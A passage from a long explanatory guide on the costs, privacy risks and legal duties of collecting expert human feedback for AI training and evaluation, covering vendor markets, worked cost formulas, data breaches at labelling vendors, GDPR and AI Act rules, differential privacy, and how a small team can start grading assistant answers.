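A task with a faulty grader wastes the computing used to train on it as well as the money paid to the vendor. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, which is twelve times the price of a $200 task.

### Who is buying

Developers have moved their spending towards specialists. Scale AI began with many contractors who labelled text and images, then gradually added better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Even so, OpenAI shifted work to newer suppliers such as Mercor. In September 2025 xAI laid off about 500 generalist annotators and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

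Mercor has grown fastest. SiliconANGLE (2025) put its annualised revenue at $100 million in March 2025 and over $450 million that September, though some of the increase probably came from customers who left Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of it. By June 2026 the annualised figure was $2 billion. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it is well above what the company has taken in. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) put Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models that other products run on.

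Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. A customer therefore spends about $1.50 for every dollar an expert receives, and still has to write instructions and check the results.

The size of the workforce is harder to establish. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by Mercor's chief executive (Foody, 2026), reports more than five million experts in the company's network. Mercor says it pays over $4 million a day. At $111 an hour, that buys about 36,000 hours, or eight-hour days for about 4,500 people, so most of the five million must be doing little or no paid work at any one time.

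Estimates of total spending are rough. *Feeding the machine* reports guesses by investors and insiders that AI developers would spend over $10 billion on data in 2025, most of it from about five companies. An analyst at PitchBook told CNN in early 2026 that the market was worth at least $17 billion.

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They compare the revenue of several labelling companies with the cost of the final training runs of six leading models, and leave out earlier experiments, which are expensive. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, while Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in a year. Human data probably still costs a leading laboratory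 less than computing does. The opposite may be true for a company that adapts an existing model, because its training runs are cheap.

### The price of a usable judgement

A team can compare judges by what it pays for each judgement it keeps:

$$C = \frac{w \times t \times n \times (1+o)}{k}$$

Here $w$ is the hourly wage, $t$ the hours per reading, $n$ the average number of readers per item, $o$ the overhead as a share of wages, and $k$ the share of judgements the team keeps.

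The following inputs are invented. A crowd worker earns $15 an hour and takes three minutes per draft. Five workers read each draft, and the team keeps 80% of the results. An expert earns $120 an hour and takes six minutes per draft. A second expert reads one draft in five, so $n$ is 1.2, and the team keeps 95% of the results. Overhead is 30% in both cases.

$$C_{crowd} = \frac{15 \times 0.05 \times 5 \times 1.3}{0.80} = 6.09$$

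$$C_{expert} = \frac{120 \times 0.10 \times 1.2 \times 1.3}{0.95} = 19.71$$

The expert earns eight times as much per hour as a crowd worker, but her judgement costs only about three times as much as the crowd's, because the crowd needs five readers. Small changes to the inputs can widen this gap or reverse it.

| Change to the example | Crowd | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.09 | $19.71 |
| Each crowd worker needs ten minutes | $20.31 | $19.71 |
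| The team keeps only a fifth of the crowd's results | $24.38 | $19.71 |
| The expert earns $60 an hour and a checklist halves her time | $6.09 | $4.93 |
| The expert earns $300 an hour | $6.09 | $49.26 |
| Three experts read every draft | $6.09 | $49.26 |
| The expert needs an hour per item | $6.09 | $197.05 |

The second row is realistic for specialist questions, since outsiders spent over half an hour on each GPQA question they attempted. The last row is also realistic, because OpenAI's graders in GDPval took more than an hour per comparison. Six minutes is enough to check a notice deadline in a familiar contract but may be much too short for a financial model or a legal brief.

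Overhead adds to the cost of expert feedback. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality is hard. At Mercor's apparent markup of about 50%, the expert judgement in the example would cost $22.74, not including the buyer's own staff.

### Adding the cost of a mistake

A cheap label can be expensive if it is wrong and nobody notices. If a share $e$ of the kept judgements are wrong, and each undetected error costs the company $L$ on average, the full cost is

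$$C_{total} = C + eL$$

The expert is worth her extra $13.62 when

$$L > \frac{13.62}{e_{crowd} - e_{expert}}$$

In the earlier example of majority voting, five crowd workers voting together were wrong 76% of the time on contracts with an automatic renewal clause, and the expert was wrong 15% of the time. For these contracts, the expert is the better buy if an undetected error costs more than about $22. A missed notice deadline that commits the company to another year of cleaning costs far more than that.

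On simple contracts, the crowd was wrong only 1% of the time. The expert was less accurate and more expensive, so she would not be worth hiring for them at any value of $L$. Across the mixed workload, the two were almost equally accurate, and an error would have to cost nearly $1,400 to justify paying the expert. A manager who looked only at that average might reject expert review altogether and leave the renewal clauses to crowd workers, who usually get them wrong.

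$L$ also depends on how the team uses the label. One wrong label among 10,000 training comparisons does very little damage. A wrong label in the gold set is worse, because the team may use it to judge every later version of the assistant.

### What working conditions do to the labels

Shorter time limits lower the nominal price of a judgement. If the expert in the example had three minutes instead of six, her judgement would cost $9.85. But if the share of usable judgements also fell by half, there would be no saving, and a buyer who doesn't check the labels wouldn't notice the drop.

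Bianet interviewed a communications expert, identified as Victoria, who had worked for a leading AI developer through a vendor. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers who exceeded it were not paid. The project's workforce tripled, and her hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines. She left after a little over two months.

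This is one person's account and doesn't measure label quality, but each change would plausibly make the labels worse. Experts who lose pay for going over time have a reason to approve a long answer without reading all of it. Turnover replaces experts who know the guidelines with people who haven't learned them yet. When nobody answers questions about the rules, each expert makes up an answer, and the resulting differences in their labels look like professional disagreement.

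Sudden cancellations have a similar effect. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that more than 5,000 people worked on Musen, a project Mercor ran for Meta, at its peak. Contractors had expected the project to last until the end of the year, but Mercor ended it early, and they then received offers of similar work for less money. Mercor called the information inaccurate without saying which part. When a project is canceled, the buyer loses people who have learned what it wants, and teaching them that takes up most of the first weeks of a contract.

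Vendors monitor contractors partly to stop them from using AI. Mint reports that Mercor requires time-tracking software and says it has caught some people using AI to criticise AI. The problem extends to very large projects. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes a 404 Media investigation that found contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. One document mentioned individual projects with more than 10,000 people.

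Reviewers have few good ways to detect when workers use AI. Detection tools are unreliable, so OpenAI's contractors had instructions not to use them and to look instead for patterns such as repeated wording and unusual speed. These signs can also mislead. An expert may work fast because she knows the subject, and a vendor that wrongly accuses her loses a good judge.

Undeclared AI use raises the cost of each genuine expert judgement. If 30% of the judgements came from a model, each genuine one would cost $28.16 instead of $19.71. The buyer can't discard the model's judgements because it doesn't know which they are. They may even look like the best work in the set, since answers from the same model tend to agree. A team using the set to check its AI judge against experts would then be checking it partly against another AI.

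Close monitoring can also lead to legal costs. Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and invasive screen monitoring, according to Bianet. Yandex, the Russian search company, pays its experts less than Mercor but has a reputation for steadier work and better team leaders. One of its contractors worked on a project for two years before learning by email that it was over. A buyer who needs consistent labels might do better with a stable team at a modest rate than with a high rate and constant turnover. This is a guess, since none of these reports compares the labels.

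### An employee's time is not free

A company that uses its own lawyer pays no vendor margin, but someone still has to prepare the drafts and record the results. If employing the lawyer also costs $120 an hour and overhead falls to 10%, each usable judgement costs $16.67, a saving of about $3.

Her salary may badly understate the cost, though. If the company has to pay an outside firm $400 an hour for the legal work she puts aside, the same judgement costs $55.58. If she labels drafts in a quiet week, it costs almost nothing extra. Her manager will notice the difference when a negotiation runs late, but the accounts will rarely show it because her salary is the same in both cases.

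Turnaround is the larger problem. At six minutes each, 1,000 drafts would take her 100 hours. With three hours a week to spare, she would need almost eight months, while a vendor could spread the work across many people and deliver in six weeks. Lambert stresses that preference comparisons help most when the answers come from the current model or a closely related one, so many of hers would be out of date before she finished. Her factual corrections would last longer, because the notice deadline for the cleaning contract, for example, is the same whichever model drafts the reply.

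Employees who label on top of a full job get tired, but contractors may be just as tired. El Cronista describes a hospital doctor who works 50 to 60 hours of night shifts a week and spends about ten more hours training AI on her days off. An employer at least knows how busy its own staff have been, and can limit a lawyer, for example, to labelling drafts for half an hour at a time.

Some AI developers now do more of the work themselves. Barber and Denain report that these developers want to avoid vendors' margins, keep their training priorities confidential and use their own expertise in subjects such as AI research. According to tomwong001 in *The data industry is still immature*, some Chinese laboratories do so because they find vendors' data poor. Their researchers spend a lot of time building environments by hand, which leaves them less time for other work.

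### Is a small expert set enough?

Vila Suero's case for affordability relied largely on LIMA, the 2023 project that trained a model on 1,000 examples. In 43% of cases, crowd workers judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's. But about 750 of the examples came from online forums and how-to guides, and the researchers wrote most of the others, so LIMA was not a test of domain experts. The researchers argued that the model had already gained its knowledge in earlier training and needed only to learn how an assistant should answer. That fits the later finding that imitation training changed models' style without improving their knowledge. A thousand examples might teach the contract assistant to state the deadline first and name a colleague to ask, but they would be much less likely to teach it to handle every kind of renewal clause.

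Later work provides better evidence that small training sets can work for narrow tasks. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini after training on about 600 examples. Zhu and Kang estimate that the examples cost $60,000 to produce, assuming $100 each, compared with $360 for computing. The $60,000 figure could easily be several times too high or too low. The task is also unusually well suited to small training sets, because a computer can run a query and check the result, so the model can learn from many attempts at one example.

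Training broader abilities has taken more data. MiniMax-M1, a general reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples in reinforcement learning, which would have cost $14 million at the same assumed price. The cost of learning from an expert's comments falls in between. A lawyer would need 500 hours for the first reviews in Ye and Benton's lightest fine-tuning method, which would cost $60,000 in wages at $120 an hour. Each update would add to that cost.

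Small sets of tasks also become less useful as the model improves, because a task is useful for training only while the model sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds at it. One of the people Barber and Denain interviewed suggested discarding a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. Experts find it difficult to write problems that stay hard enough. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, has written problems he was sure no model would solve for two years, then watched ChatGPT answer within half an hour, according to Dagens PS. A speech consultant quoted by Al Bayan found that a model relied less on her corrections within weeks. Anyone who keeps training a model therefore has to keep paying experts.

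Evaluation is much cheaper. At the example's price, the 200 labels the lawyer could use to estimate the assistant's failure rate would cost about $3,900. A company could buy these labels before deciding whether its assistant needs training.

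## Does collecting feedback in-house protect privacy?

Labelling 200 drafts to measure an assistant's failure rate costs fairly little, but someone has to read 200 real conversations to do it. Vila Suero's second claim was that privacy is a reason to use an organisation's own experts. Keeping the work in-house means one fewer outside company holds the conversations, but they can still leak through the software the team uses, the colleagues who read them and the trained model.

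### One question on its way to a training set

Suppose a customer asks her bank's assistant whether she can pause her mortgage payments for three months, because her husband Daniel has been off work since a cancer diagnosis in January. The assistant looks up her balance and payment history, along with an unadvertised internal rule that allows a pause on request after two years of on-time payments. It then wrongly tells her to apply at a branch, so the data team sends the conversation to one of the bank's mortgage specialists for correction.

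| Step | Who can see the record | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | Engineers, and any outside company that hosts the log or the model | The customer's debts, Daniel's diagnosis, the unadvertised rule |
| Queue for review | The data team and anyone with wide access to the feedback tool | The same details, in a second copy |
| Review | The mortgage specialist, perhaps a second reviewer | Whatever they recognise, remember or copy |
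| Stored judgement | The data team, perhaps the specialist's manager | The specialist's identity, speed, opinions and mistakes |
| AI judge's prompt | The company that runs the judge | Any customer details and comments in the examples |
| Training set | Developers, and any outside company that does the training | Thousands of such records in one file |
| Trained model | Everyone who uses the assistant | Text the model has memorised |

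Daniel never used the assistant, so he has no reason to suspect that anyone is reading about his illness. The bank may also send the record outside the bank without noticing. If the team puts the specialist's corrected examples in the prompt of an AI judge run by another company, that company receives the details in those examples every time the judge grades a draft.

A trained model can reveal private details from its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce training passages word for word. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one document.

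The risk depends on the form of the feedback. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), Pappu, Porter and colleagues studied models that complete computer code. A model was much less likely to memorise examples used for reward modelling and reinforcement learning than examples used directly for fine-tuning. But most of what it memorised during fine-tuning remained after the later steps. Models repeated more training data when trained with a method similar to direct preference optimisation, which learns directly from preferences, than with reinforcement learning.

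The riskiest feedback for the bank is therefore probably the specialist's own corrected answer. If she writes "I'm sorry to hear about Daniel's diagnosis", fine-tuning teaches the model to produce those words. Her choice between two drafts would usually teach the model much less of the text.

### What has leaked from vendors

The best-documented recent case is the breach at Mercor. It began with LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that a group called TeamPCP added code to LiteLLM that stole login credentials. TechInformed dates the attack to 24 March 2026, five days after the same operation compromised Trivy, a tool for finding security flaws. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

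The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor said it was investigating but declined to tell reporters whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data, so the extent of the theft is uncertain.

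PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) counted at least seven class actions against Mercor by 23 April. They allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor strongly disputes these claims. If screenshots did leak, they matter to customers as well as contractors, because a screenshot taken during a labelling task can include the record the worker is labelling.

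Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated the breach. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* argues that clients worried most that rivals would learn their training methods. The breach didn't deter investors for long, and by July Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

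Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked confidential, and others listed contractors' private email addresses. Scale AI said it would investigate and stopped its staff from sharing documents publicly.

Meta bought its stake in Scale AI that same month. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale AI's largest customer, planned to leave because it feared a competitor could learn about its research plans. That fear was reasonable even without a breach, because the instructions and sample tasks a customer gives a vendor reveal what the customer is trying to improve. A bank faces a milder version of this problem if its vendor also works for another bank.

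Vendors can also receive confidential material belonging to a company that has never hired them. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs. Under the instructions, contractors had to remove confidential and personal information first, so each contractor had to decide what an employer would consider secret. One allegation against Mercor is that it trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Even if the bank reviewed every conversation in-house, a former mortgage specialist could still upload its lending rules to a vendor.

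### Would an in-house team have been safer?

LiteLLM is popular with teams that build their own tools, so a bank that had avoided Mercor could still have installed the same malicious code. More than 2,500 organisations may have lost credentials, according to *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

LiteLLM was compromised again in October. In May, its developers had accidentally published a master key to an internal tool. They removed the file but didn't cancel the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). An attacker used the key to obtain access tokens for the project's code, three of them according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), and published a compromised version on 21 October. The main Python download site offered that version for about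 two hours, and the security company Wiz counted roughly 49,000 downloads. Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

If the bank leaves out the vendor, one fewer organisation can leak its records. Suppose each organisation holding the bank's records has an independent 2% chance of a leak each year. If the bank, a hosting company and a vendor all hold them, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.98^3$, or 5.9%. Without the vendor, it is 4.0%. The real benefit could be larger, because a vendor with many customers is an attractive target. It could also be smaller, or negative, if a data team's hastily built feedback tool is easier to break into than the vendor's systems.

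### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether a colleague or a contractor reads the data. Several of its duties apply directly to feedback.

Purpose limitation means that the bank may collect personal data only for specific purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. The customer wrote in to get help with her mortgage. Unless she consents to training or a law provides for it, the bank has to consider how closely training is linked to that purpose, what she would expect, how sensitive the data is, how training could affect her and what safeguards exist. Checking whether the assistant answered her correctly is closer to the original purpose than training a product to sell to other banks.

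Under the GDPR's data minimisation principle, the bank may use only the data it needs. The specialist needs to see the payment history, but not Daniel's name or diagnosis. The GDPR also prohibits the use of health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Explicit consent is one, but the customer can't give it on Daniel's behalf. Deleting the diagnosis before anyone reviews the conversation would be simpler.

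A vendor that handles the data on the bank's behalf is a processor. Its contract with the bank has to limit it to the bank's documented instructions, bind its workers to confidentiality, control its use of subcontractors and require it to delete or return the data when the work ends. The bank doesn't need this contract with in-house reviewers, but it usually needs one with a company that hosts its feedback tool.

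If the work is likely to create a high risk for people, the bank has to carry out an impact assessment before starting. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and sets out the risks and safeguards. Reading large numbers of conversations about debt and illness would probably count as high risk, whoever reads them.

These rules may change. The EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The privacy group noyb objects that the position would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, The Paypers reports in *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position. Negotiations on the final text come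 after that, so a team planning a project in late 2026 has to follow the existing GDPR.

Reports also differ on what the proposal would do to pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. Noyb believes that much of it would fall outside the GDPR. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the definition of personal data would stay the same, and that a new article, following a ruling by the EU's highest court, would cover when pseudonymised data counts as personal data. Under that approach, the same record can be personal data for the organisation that controls it and for its processors, but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone.

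The distinction does not help with in-house review, because the bank can match the codes to its customers. A pseudonymised conversation is still personal data when the mortgage specialist reads it, or when a vendor working on the bank's instructions does.

In the United States, the privacy rule under the health law HIPAA covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It wouldn't normally apply to the bank, but it would apply to a hospital with an assistant for patients' families. The hospital needs a written agreement with a vendor before sending it patients' information. If the hospital's own nurses do the reviewing, it still has to restrict them to the minimum information necessary for the task.

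Data that no longer identifies patients falls outside the HIPAA rule. A hospital can de-identify data by removing 18 kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know of a way to identify someone from what remains. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. The first method removes most dates apart from the year, but a doctor judging advice about a dying patient may need to know whether the last drip was yesterday or a month ago. The second can preserve more of this detail, but the hospital has to pay for the expert.

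### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The bank's assistant probably isn't high-risk while it only answers questions, but it would be if it assessed whether individual customers were creditworthy. The provider would then have to document where the training data came from, how it was labelled, and why any personal data in it was originally collected. The data would also have to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, so careless feedback could create a legal problem.

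These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, which include employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

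The new regulation also contains the clearest legal support for Vila Suero's claim. A bank may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in its system if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. The data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties", which on a plain reading rules out sending it to a vendor. The bank must also restrict access to authorised staff and delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

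Complying with the AI Act does not satisfy the GDPR. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that data protection rules still apply alongside the Act, with narrow exceptions.

### Colleagues who read, and colleagues whose work is recorded

In-house review can be worse for privacy than outside review because the reviewer may know the people involved. A contractor in another country will never meet the two people in the mortgage question. The bank's specialist may live in the same town as them and know that Daniel's wife hasn't told her family about their debts. Many employees also bank with their employer, so the specialist could find a question from a coworker in her queue.

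Feedback software can make it easy to give many people access. In 2023 Argilla advertised that an organisation could add unlimited users and spread the work among hundreds of its own experts. This helps a team finish sooner, but the bank does not need to show each conversation to hundreds of people. It should give reviewers only the items assigned to them, keep them away from cases at their own branch, and record who opens each item.

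In-house feedback also affects the reviewer's privacy, because the records a data team keeps to check its labels show how fast the specialist works, how often she is wrong and whether she contradicts herself. If the bank has only two mortgage specialists, calling her "Reviewer 2" won't hide her identity.

A manager could use such records in an employee's appraisal, although they may be poor evidence of how well she does her job. She might have received harder cases, or been right when the gold label was wrong. Using the records this way could also make the feedback less reliable. If a low agreement score can cost her a bonus, she has a reason to guess what her colleague will say and to approve drafts she doubts.

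The GDPR protects the specialist as well as the customer. She can ask for a copy of the data about her, and the bank needs a lawful reason to use it. Her consent will rarely be enough, because an employee can't easily refuse an employer. In Germany, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees. If the bank used an AI system to evaluate her performance from these records, that system would itself be high-risk under the AI Act.

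Her corrections could also help the bank automate part of her job. Futurism describes Mercor as recruiting underemployed experts to train models to do work that nobody will hire them for any more, but those experts are contractors who applied for that task. An employee may have agreed only to help fix the assistant, and the bank may see no need to negotiate over her feedback because it already pays her salary. Lin and colleagues found that an expert's past scores can help a model imitate her more than her stated criteria do, so the stored judgements are valuable even if she never explains them.

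Before she labels anything, the bank could agree in writing not to use feedback data in appraisals. It could also put in writing who may see individual scores and for how long, and what it plans to automate. Someone outside her line of management could hold the list that links identifiers to names. This would make it harder for a manager to deal with a careless reviewer, but the data team could still retrain her or stop using her labels.

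### What the safeguards cost

Redaction removes identifying details before review. Software can do most of this cheaply, but even a small error rate affects many conversations. Suppose a tool finds 98% of identifying details and a conversation contains six. The chance that it removes all six is $0.98^6$, or 89%, so about 1,100 of every 10,000 conversations would still contain at least one identifying detail. Redacting more aggressively also removes facts that reviewers need, and missing information made HealthBench's physicians disagree more often. If the tool deleted the mortgage customer's payment dates, the specialist couldn't tell whether the two-year rule applied.

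Pseudonyms preserve more of the meaning. The software can replace "Daniel" with "the customer's husband" and use the same code for the customer throughout, so the reviewer can follow the conversation. But someone has to guard the key that links codes to customers. Pseudonyms also do little to protect people whose circumstances are unusual, such as a lighthouse keeper with a mortgage, because they are easy to find without a name.

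A team can avoid using real records by writing new cases that pose the same difficulty. The specialist might invent a married couple whose circumstances are different but who qualify for the pause under the same rule. At $120 an hour and 15 minutes a case, writing 200 cases would cost $6,000, not including the cost of judging answers. Invented questions also tend to be tidier than real ones and to reflect what their writers expect. Like *STAR*'s testers, those writers may overlook the ordinary requests that users complain about. A language model can write cases more cheaply, but if it works from real conversations, someone has to check that it hasn't copied details from them.

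Self-hosted tools keep the feedback on machines the organisation controls. In 2023, Argilla could be self-hosted or run on Hugging Face's servers, and a cloud service was planned, so choosing a tool for in-house experts didn't guarantee that the data stayed in-house. Hosting a tool properly requires someone to manage accounts, backups and updates. Waiting a few days before installing new releases would have avoided October's compromised version of LiteLLM, which was available for only two hours. But the delay would also leave the bank exposed for longer when a release fixes a serious flaw.

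Deleting conversations sooner limits how many a thief can take. If the bank queues 1,000 conversations a day, a breach could expose 30,000 of them when each is kept for a month, and 365,000 when each is kept for a year. Once a conversation is deleted, the team can't go back to it when a label looks wrong, but it could keep a small gold set of rewritten cases for longer and delete the originals. Deleting a record doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so the team should redact records before training.

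Differential privacy addresses what the trained model can reveal. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. Ignoring $\delta$, adding the mortgage conversation at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ could make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. The usual method caps how much each example can change the model during a training step, then adds enough random noise to obscure any single example's contribution.

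The noise also obscures some of what the model should learn. Yu, Naik and colleagues measured this in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2022), on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their larger model was right 90.2% of the time after ordinary training and 87.8% after private training with $\varepsilon = 6.7$. This drop of 2.4 percentage points means about a quarter more errors.

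The formal guarantee at that setting is also weak. Since $e^{6.7}$ is about 800, one record could in principle make some outcome 800 times as likely, although real attacks usually achieve much less. The guarantee is weaker still for a customer with several conversations in the data, because the formula covers one record at a time. For five records, the limit on $\varepsilon$ is five times as high.

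A small expert dataset makes the trade-off harder. Yu and colleagues' task had almost 400,000 training examples, so the noise needed to hide one of them was small compared with the combined signal. With only 1,000 corrections from the bank's specialist, the same protection would probably reduce accuracy much more. The bank would do better to rewrite those 1,000 answers without personal details, which would also keep Daniel's illness out of the training file.

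## How can a data team build a feedback process from the start?

Vila Suero's third claim was that feedback is affordable if a team starts collecting it during its first experiments. A new team can't simply order 200 labels, though, because it doesn't yet know what the lawyer should look for. A small team, say one engineer, one analyst and the company lawyer, could work it out in this order:

1. Log every prompt, answer and source from the first prototype onwards.
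2. Name one expert who decides what counts as good.
3. Have her pass or fail 50 to 100 real answers and write down why.
4. Group her reasons into types of failure.
5. Write guidelines and build a gold set.
6. Automate checks for the frequent failures.
7. Sample live answers, including ones nobody complained about.
8. Bring in outside or crowd workers for tasks the team can now specify exactly.

### The log and the person who decides

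For each question, the engineer should save the full prompt, the contract passages the system found, the answer, the model version and the date. Suppose the assistant tells the office manager that the company can leave its cleaning contract in March. The team can tell from the log whether the system never found the renewal clause or misread it. They would fix the search in the first case and the model in the second. The rules on redaction and deletion apply from the first day, because colleagues who try out a prototype ask about real contracts.

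*How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies let a single expert, a "benevolent dictator", settle questions of quality. Having one decider keeps the standard consistent and spares the team long arguments. If a team needs five experts to judge one exchange, the product's scope may be too broad.

The drawback is that the company lawyer's mistakes become the standard. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) describes a good test case as one on which two experts working separately would reach the same verdict. ("Evals" are tests of an AI system.) To check for this, a second lawyer could label 20 of the first lawyer's drafts without seeing her verdicts. If they disagree on six, the team has a problem to solve before it collects more labels. Even if they agree on all 20, they could still disagree on as many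 as one draft in seven overall.

The team needs more than one decision-maker when the assistant covers contracts under several countries' laws, or when an error could cost more than a second opinion. It also needs other people for questions that legal training doesn't cover, such as whether office managers understand the assistant's answers.

### Reading the first hundred answers

The lawyer now reads real answers, marks each pass or fail, and adds a sentence or two. She might write "Fail. Missed the automatic renewal; the deadline was 1 January" or "Pass, but far too long". Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each record, since an early error often causes the later ones (*Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, 2025).

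In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend reading 100 varied records. A person should read at least the first 30 without AI help, because a model's early suggestions can bias the reader. After that, a model can search for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. They advise reading more than 100 if new records still reveal new kinds of failure.

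*AI Evals*, which collects the pair's answers to common questions, describes a minimum version in which someone spends 30 minutes reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. That allows at most a minute and a half per output, which is enough to notice a rude reply but not to check a renewal clause. If the lawyer spent ten minutes on each answer, including writing down her reason, 100 answers would take her about 17 hours. At three hours a week, she would need almost six weeks, so 50 answers is a more realistic first batch. She could also spend an hour talking through a few answers while the analyst takes notes, which *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?* recommends when expert time is short.

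A sample this small gives only a rough failure rate. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen answers fail, the margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100}} = \pm 0.059$$

or about six percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. This formula breaks down when no answers fail, because it then gives a margin of zero. Instead, the team can ask how high the true rate $p$ could be and still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

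$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

A system can get a perfect score on 100 answers and still have a failure rate of about 3%, which would mean 30 bad answers a week if it gives 1,000. For other sample sizes, the failure rate that a perfect score allows is roughly three divided by the number of answers, or about 6% for 50 answers.

Small samples are better at revealing that a common type of failure exists. The table gives the chance of seeing a failure at least once.

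| Share of answers with this failure | In 30 answers | In 50 answers | In 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 79% | 92% | 99% |
| 2% | 45% | 64% | 87% |
| 1% | 26% | 39% | 63% |

Small samples can also show large improvements. Anthropic argues that 20 to 50 test cases are enough early on, because each change to a young system usually has an obvious effect. The arithmetic supports this. If failures drop from 12 in 20 to 4 in 20, the improvement is 40 points with a margin of about 28, so it is probably real. Later improvements are smaller. If failures drop from 10 in 100 to 5 in another 100, the improvement is 5 points with a margin of about 7, so it could easily be luck.

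These calculations assume random selection. Husain and Shankar recommend choosing varied records, which helps the team find more kinds of failure but makes unusual questions more common in the sample than in real use. The lawyer could read 50 random answers to estimate the failure rate and then 50 varied ones to look for new problems. The team should keep the two counts separate.

### Why standards change during grading

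Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people have trouble writing grading criteria before they start grading. They gave nine experienced developers a tool called EvalGen and a task in which a model picked out names, such as those of companies, from 100 tweets. The tool suggested criteria and wrote automatic tests for them, while the developers marked outputs good or bad.

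Five of the nine developers changed their standards as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two developers had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's output, both wanted to require this of only most of the names. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One developer twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

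Seven of the nine developers went to the criteria before grading anything, and some regretted it. One thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. When asked whether the finished tests matched their grades, the developers gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7.

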